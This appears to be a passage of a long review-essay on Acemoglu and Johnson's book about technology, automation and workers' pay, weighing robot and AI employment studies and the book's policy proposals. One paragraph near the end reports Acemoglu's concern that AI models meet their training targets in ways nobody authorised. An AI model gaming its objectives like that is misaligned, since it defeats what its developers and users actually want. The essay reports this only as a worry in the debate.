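In a review published by the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, the reviewer accepts much of this history but finds it one-sided. The reviewer thinks the book treats the rise of top incomes as a natural result of markets and technology, when the well-off also depend on political power. Governments enforce the patents and copyrights behind fortunes in software and vaccines. American factory workers compete with cheaper foreign labour, while highly paid professionals such as doctors are protected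 from it. Large banks profit from the expectation that the state will rescue them. Johnson has written extensively about this elsewhere, but the book mentions it only in passing.

This criticism is a little unfair, since chapter 8 includes business lobbying and taxes among the causes. But CEPR identifies a real gap, because the automation estimates discussed below compare broad groups of workers, such as graduates and people who left school early. Even if automation explained all of the pay difference between those groups, it would not explain the fortunes at the very top.

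In *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, written for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2024) calls the book's thesis radical and reads it as saying that governance, rather than competition, determines whether technology benefits society. Stated that baldly, the thesis does not fit the book's own examples. Ford raised pay to stop workers leaving for other jobs, and governance makes some people rich by restricting competition through patents and protected professions.

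### How much did automation matter?

Acemoglu and Restrepo have tried to measure how the balance between automation and new tasks changed. They cannot observe tasks directly, so they infer them from the labour share in each industry. After allowing for changes in wages and prices, they count a fall in an industry's labour share as displacement by automation and a rise as the effect of new tasks. The two effects roughly cancelled out from 1947 to 1987, but from 1987 to 2017 displacement was much faster and new tasks appeared much more slowly.

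Weaker unions or less generous managers would also lower an industry's labour share, so this method could wrongly attribute their effects to automation. In the WIDER lecture, Acemoglu and Johnson reply that the results correlate with separate measures of automation and new tasks. This correlation makes their interpretation more credible, but some of the displacement they measure may still be lost bargaining power.

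Acemoglu and Restrepo's best-known estimate compares groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. They calculated how far each group had specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries, and found that the most exposed groups did worst. They attribute 50–70% of the changes in the wage structure, meaning differences in pay between groups, to automation. This estimate does not measure how much automation slowed the growth of average pay. Smith argues that average pay has largely kept up with productivity and that both slowed together. He also points out that wage inequality stopped rising in the early 2010s, although companies kept automating.

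In a newer paper, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, May 2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo reach a similar estimate, attributing 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980 to automation. They trace about a fifth of this contribution to firms automating jobs that paid more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 in another job, and a machine can do the work for $28. The firm saves $2 an hour by automating, but the economy loses $8, because it spends $28 to free a worker whose time is worth $20 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that such losses cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation. Acemoglu told MIT Economics that this may be one reason American productivity figures are "fairly pitiful" despite so many new technologies.

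### Robots

*Robots and Jobs* tests the theory on a single technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They measured each area's exposure to robots by combining its earlier mix of industries with the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. They used European figures to exclude purely American reasons for buying robots, such as bad labour relations in a particular industry. Then they compared how jobs and wages changed after 1990 in areas with more and less exposure.

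| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | In the local area | In the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in work | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Average wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | about 3.3 |

The national losses are smaller than the local ones because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and higher profits, but the national estimates depend on assumptions about how regions trade. The local results are more secure because the exposed areas had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the results hold without the car industry, which uses the most robots.

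Even so, the United States added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so by these estimates robots lowered national wages by less than half of one per cent. Other information technology had no negative effect on jobs or wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo see this as support for their view that automation differs from other investment. Smith sees it as a problem for chapter 8, which blames digital technologies much more broadly, and the evidence favours Smith on that point.

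Later studies of American regions disagree. Vu and Yin (2026), in *Automation and Disability*, used a very similar design for 1993 to 2014 and found that robots reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points among workers with disabilities and 3.7 among others. These losses are so much larger than Acemoglu and Restrepo's that neither set of estimates is strong evidence on its own. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied 2005 to 2016 and found that robots at first replaced workers but later added jobs. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, puts the later gain at 13 to 16 jobs per robot. The reversal came mainly from the car industry, which collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered, so some of those jobs may have returned for reasons unrelated to robots. *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies* finds that newer digital technologies raised American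 employment overall between 2012 and 2019.

Smith lists studies from Spain, Canada, Japan and elsewhere in which companies that adopted robots hired more people, and says they contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo. He describes their finding as one about companies, but *Robots and Jobs* compares local areas, and a company can grow by taking business from its rivals. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots added jobs while their competitors lost them. Of 55,390 firms, 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015, and employment in those firms grew about 11% more than in similar firms. Where competitors with 10% of the sales in a firm's industries bought robots, the firm's own employment fell by about 2.5%. With larger firms given more weight, the buyers' hiring raised industry employment by 0.7% and their rivals' losses lowered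 it by 3.9%, a net fall of 3.2%.

These figures leave out jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries. In Germany, each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but growth in services seems to have kept overall local employment from falling, according to research summarised in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, whose work the same survey describes, used changes in robot prices and found that cheaper robots raised employment across the industries that adopted them. Their study is harder for Acemoglu and Restrepo to answer than the company studies because it also counts domestic rivals, so business lost by those rivals cannot explain the result. Some of the gains may still have come at the expense of foreign competitors.

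### Did workers ever change the technology?

Smith's most serious objection is that the book gives no example of a union or government pushing a company to choose a different technology for the benefit of workers. The unions of the 1960s demanded training, which helped workers adapt to machines that others had already chosen. Sarewitz (2024), also reviewing the book, doubts that there is a "choice" in any ordinary sense at the scale that affects wages, because technologies emerge from so many institutions, interests and beliefs at once.

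The GM example is only a partial answer to this. The UAW neither invented numerical control nor prevented its invention. But it was bargaining over more than training, because the amount of work left on the shop floor depends on whether an operator or an office programmer writes a machine's instructions. The book's definition of the direction of technology includes how people use it, so by that definition the UAW did change the direction, at least in some plants. The German and Japanese examples are similar, since manufacturers there also used robots but built different jobs around them.

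Smith is right about invention. Acemoglu and Johnson's best evidence that working conditions influence what people invent is American machinery, which was shaped by a shortage of skilled workers that no union or government had arranged. A union could imitate a shortage by making labour expensive, but *Automation and Rent Dissipation* suggests that employers would respond by automating the expensive jobs, since the jobs they automated were disproportionately those that paid above the market rate.

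## Artificial intelligence and the proposals to redirect it

In chapter 9, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that companies are using artificial intelligence (AI) much as they used other software after 1980, to replace workers and watch them more closely. They were writing about the AI systems of around 2022, which they expected to bring small gains in most tasks.

### Imitating workers

Older software could automate only routine tasks, such as typing, because a programmer had to write out every step. AI learns from examples of what people do, so companies can try it on less predictable work such as customer service. Acemoglu and Johnson doubted that it would do this work well, and the economist Joshua Gans quotes their reasons at length in his 2023 review, *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* They argue that people have built up their skills over centuries, and that much of what people know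 depends on context and is hard to transfer to an algorithm. A company that replaces them is therefore likely to get so-so automation. In the book's example, AI experts predicted that hospitals would soon stop needing radiologists, but demand for them grew after 2016 because a full diagnosis took more situational and social intelligence than machines had.

Acemoglu and Johnson also worry about monitoring. In a later policy memo with their MIT colleague David Autor, which MIT Sloan summarises in *AI needs to be more 'pro-worker'*, they write that increased surveillance is reducing workers' say over their jobs.

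Acemoglu and Johnson expect poorer countries to suffer most. These countries have plenty of workers and little capital, so labour-saving technology suits them badly, yet they import most of their technology from rich countries, which develop it for their own needs. The argument is plausible, but it was a forecast. Smith points to a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and three other economists, which compared American occupations and industries and found no link between exposure to AI and the growth of jobs or wages.

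Seabright complains in his TLS review that the book first calls the promise of AI an illusion with limited impact on employment and then, a few pages later, calls AI "the mother of all inappropriate technologies". The idea of so-so automation partly answers this, because if managers overrate a weak technology, workers lose their tasks whether or not it does them well. But a technology that hardly affects employment cannot do much harm by taking jobs, so Acemoglu and Johnson also need to claim that the effect will grow.

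### Machine usefulness

As an alternative, Acemoglu and Johnson propose machine usefulness, which means designing machines to be useful to people instead of to imitate them. They trace the goal of imitation to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed testing whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. Other pioneers wanted computers to extend what people could do. J. C. R. Licklider, who later funded much of the early research on computer networks, wrote in 1960 about tightly coupling human brains and computers. In 1968, Douglas Engelbart demonstrated the computer mouse, on-screen editing and links between documents. In his Markus' Academy lecture, Acemoglu credits this vision with the mouse and the internet, and says AI could likewise give workers new tasks, better information and more autonomy.

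Smith writes that the book has no example of an engineer who created a technology to benefit workers. Engelbart comes close, since he set out to help people do difficult work rather than replace them, but he could not control what followed. The mouse and the easy-to-use screen helped managers type their own letters, which put typists out of work. Seabright argues more generally that almost every technology complements some people's skills and substitutes for other people's. Machine usefulness is a clear aim for the person using the machine, but it gives little guidance about the colleague who used to do part of that person's work.

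### Surveillance and advertising

Chapter 10 is about politics. Citizens can restrain those who direct technology only if they can stay informed and organise, and Acemoglu and Johnson fear that AI makes both harder.

Acemoglu and Johnson use China's social credit system as one example. In 2014 the government published a plan to collect records of how people and companies behave, and to reward or punish them based on those records. Chinese courts, for instance, stop people who ignore judgments from buying plane tickets. The system is a better example of the government's ambitions than of AI, because it consists mostly of separate official blacklists and has no single national score. China's online censorship and facial-recognition cameras depend on AI much more.

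In its discussion of democracies, the chapter focuses mainly on platforms funded by advertising. In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that drew comments and shares, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this change spread sensational and divisive posts, since people react to them most. Facebook's researchers had warned of the same effect, according to company documents the Wall Street Journal published in 2021. The company had reason to accept this effect, because people who stay longer see more advertisements.

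The damage to politics is harder to establish. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the site but became no less polarised. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of use, but the result casts doubt on whether a different ranking would quickly repair democratic debate.

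### The remedies

In chapter 11, Acemoglu and Johnson propose changing the narrative about technology, building countervailing powers and adopting specific policies. They use "countervailing powers" to mean unions, voters, laws and civic groups able to check those who direct technology. They cite clean energy as a precedent. Campaigners persuaded the public that fossil fuels were a problem, environmental groups put pressure on companies and politicians, and governments taxed carbon and subsidised alternatives. The cost of solar power then fell by more than 80% in the 2010s. In the lecture, Acemoglu says that even a small amount of civic engagement and government policy completely changed the technology.

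The main policies for digital technology are as follows.

| Policy | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Tax labour and capital more equally | Companies no longer save tax by replacing workers with machines |
| Subsidise technologies that raise the labour share | Developers have more reason to create tools that benefit workers |
| Support training | Workers can take on the new tasks that technology creates |
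| Break up the largest technology companies | Companies with other ideas about AI can enter the market |
| Tax digital advertising | Platforms gain less from holding users' attention and collecting their data |

The tax reform is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require the government to judge individual machines. In the earlier example, a company replaced a worker who cost 100 before tax with a machine that cost 110, because the government taxed labour at 25% and equipment at 5%. If the government taxed both at 15%, the worker would cost 115 and the machine 126.50, and the company would keep the worker.

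The subsidies require a judgement about which technologies to support. Acemoglu and Johnson regard a falling labour share as the "telltale sign" of automation, so they would subsidise the development and use of technologies that raise labour's share. They do not propose taxing automation, which they call "currently not practical" because automation is so hard to distinguish from other uses of digital technology.

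Acemoglu and Johnson think AI is harder to redirect than energy because the same AI system may replace staff at one company and help them at another. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax it without asking what the fuel was for.

The labour share is also not always a good guide to workers' pay. Highly productive automation can lower the share and still raise the wage bill, yet it would not qualify for a subsidy.

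### Who could know in advance?

Smith's main objection to the subsidies is that nobody can tell, before a technology exists, whether it will raise the labour share. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) adds that in 1765 James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. A panel of experts would therefore reward and punish inventions more or less at random. Acemoglu and Johnson use the example of radiology against the technologists, but it also supports Smith, since it shows that even the people who build AI cannot foresee its effect on jobs.

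The objection is strong for general-purpose inventions but weaker for particular products. The purpose of a self-checkout till, for example, was clear from the start. A government paying for teaching software could ask for a tool that helps teachers spot struggling pupils without knowing how AI will affect employment as a whole.

Smith would rather raise the labour share afterwards, through industry-wide bargaining, workers' representatives on company boards, and wage subsidies paid for by taxes on capital income. If the government paid 10% of wages, a worker who cost 100 would cost the company only 90, and a machine that did the same job for 95 would no longer be worth buying. Smith notes that this would also reward any invention that let a company employ more people or pay them more. The subsidy would steer technology through prices, much as the book's tax reform would, so the disagreement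 is mostly about subsidies for particular technologies.

Sarewitz calls the book's proposed policies a "grab-bag" that has nothing to do with technological choice. This criticism is fair for training, which helps workers adapt to the technologies that companies choose, but not for taxes and subsidies that change which machines are worth buying.

Smith also asks who would steer the technology, and suspects it would be Acemoglu and his friends. Acemoglu gave a different answer in October 2026, when he posted seven questions about AI on Twitter and Gans replied to each. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Acemoglu writes that democratic institutions should decide the direction of such an important technology. He is not convinced that voters are too polarised or ill-informed to decide, or that competition and the good intentions of AI leaders are enough. His answer identifies who should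 have authority, but not how voters would use it to choose between, say, two kinds of medical software.

Another question was whether people should fear superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". Acemoglu suspects the latter. Companies train AI models to do well on measures that cannot capture everything people want, and the models then meet their targets in ways nobody authorised. He would confine AI to safe uses. Gans agrees that developers build their own preferences into the models, but objects that confinement would discourage experiments and leave a few people in control of those that remain. The objection is awkward for Acemoglu, who said in the 2023 lecture that he wanted many companies to enter the market with smaller, specialised models. Such models would be easier to confine, but if each new use needed permission, large companies could cope with the wait more easily than small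 ones.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and Johnson have since developed the idea of machine usefulness into what they call pro-worker AI. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It illustrates this with two hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance, both of which might keep planes flying. One guides untrained people through every step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job. The other suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still has to use judgment, so only this tool makes a mechanic's training more valuable.

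Acemoglu and Johnson argue that AI is often better suited to assisting people than to replacing them, because an assistant can be useful without being reliable. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor although it cannot diagnose anyone by itself. Some tools do have to be reliable, since a spreadsheet that sometimes invented figures would be useless.

Acemoglu and Johnson distinguish five kinds of technology and call only one unambiguously good for workers, the kind that creates new tasks. Technologies that make workers better at existing tasks, improve machines, automate work or let less expert people do experts' jobs can all hurt some workers. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans objects most to their doubts about spreading expertise. Expertise earns more when it is scarce, so a technology that gives more people the same skill may lower its price. But schools also spread skills, and nobody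 calls universal literacy bad for workers. Gans is right that the definition has odd results. A tool that let nurses do some of a doctor's work could raise nurses' pay and make care cheaper, yet count as less clearly pro-worker than one that only gave doctors new tasks.

Gans also wants the policies to follow from a specific market failure, as carbon taxes follow from the unpriced cost of pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues name several such failures, including developers' incentives, an ideology that favours automation, and the tendency of research to continue along established paths. Some of their nine policy directions, such as tax reform, are clearly linked to these failures, while others, such as looser occupational licensing, are not.

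The proposals frustrate sympathetic readers too. After The Economist attacked Acemoglu's work in August 2026, the socialist magazine Jacobin published *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy*, which defended him as a critic of powerful technology companies but found his proposals "all too vague".

### What each author now expects

In July 2026 Acemoglu published an essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which Huxiu (2026) has translated into Chinese. In it he explains an estimate he made two years earlier, that AI would replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He had expected AI to become able to do simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20% of the work in the American economy, by the end of the 2020s. Judging by how slowly electricity and computers spread, he assumed companies would automate only a quarter of that work within the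 decade, which gives the 5%. He expected AI to raise total output by about 1.5% over the same ten years. Acemoglu admits AI models have since improved far faster than he expected, but says few applications have yet changed how companies produce things.

The same month, Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), for *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. Guggenheim reports the figure as job displacement, which fits better with the remark about disruption. On that reading, Acemoglu has doubled his estimate of the work AI will actually take over. If he meant work that AI will be able to do, the figure is half the 20% he had already allowed for.

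Acemoglu supports his argument for slow adoption with his experience of speech recognition. He began using the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997, when it was already almost 95% accurate, and expected rapid progress. The company that bought its maker soon went bankrupt, later owners turned to medical and business customers, and he finds today's desktop software only slightly better than in 2000. His example shows that a good technology can go to waste for lack of good products. But much of the trouble came from one company's bankruptcy and its successors' decisions, whereas AI has several large developers competing for customers.

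Johnson has not given a comparable figure. In *Pro-worker AI, explained*, he told MIT Sloan that pro-worker AI means using AI in ways that increase demand for human expertise. In an interview with Wong (2026), *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*, he said that by default AI would likely replace many people who do fairly routine work, including entry-level office workers. He thinks that banks will still need people to look after clients, but that AI can already handle much of their customer service and paperwork. The British government had named him chair of its new AI Economics Institute in June.

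The MIT Stone Center (2026), which Acemoglu and Johnson help direct, reported that both signed *We Must Act Now*, a July 2026 statement by economists and AI researchers. The statement calls for institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". Acemoglu signed only after helping to revise the text.

### Abilities, output and jobs

The book's low estimate of what AI can do is out of date. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that progress sped up at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are now much better at coding and other simple cognitive work. He still thought Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was unrealistic in predicting that they would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years.

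Gans argued in his 2023 review that Acemoglu and Johnson were underestimating AI. He wrote that adopting it takes so much reorganisation that companies would do so only where the gains were large, and that AI tools had raised programmers' productivity by as much as half. In his July 2026 essay, in Huxiu's translation, Acemoglu writes that engineers often spend a lot of time debugging code that AI has written, and that several studies found no significant rise in productivity at most companies that adopted AI. If so, the uses of AI are lagging behind its abilities, as he argues. These findings are weaker evidence of so-so automation, because the delay may come from work that people still have to do, such as checking code.

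More capable AI adds more to output, which helps workers, but it can also take over more of their tasks. If the labour share fell from 60% to 40%, output would have to rise by half for workers as a group to earn as much as before. The book's warning about who gains could therefore be right even if its reason for expecting small productivity gains proves wrong.

AI's effect on employment looks small so far. In July 2026 Smith reported that the employment rates of Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT's release. He adds that a few studies found that companies hired fewer workers of certain kinds after adopting AI, but that most found little effect. Overall rates can stay the same even when particular occupations lose jobs.

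The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that a larger dataset showed no widespread displacement, but that the employment gap it associates with AI had widened to 19% for young workers. A month earlier, Smith found that the employment rate of young American graduates had also barely changed. Both findings can be right if young people who cannot get jobs in the most exposed occupations find work elsewhere. The harm to them would then show up in their pay and training rather than in the employment rate. Smith also cites a study in which companies that adopted AI hired more than others in their industry. As with the French robots, that comparison cannot show whether those companies took business and jobs from their rivals.
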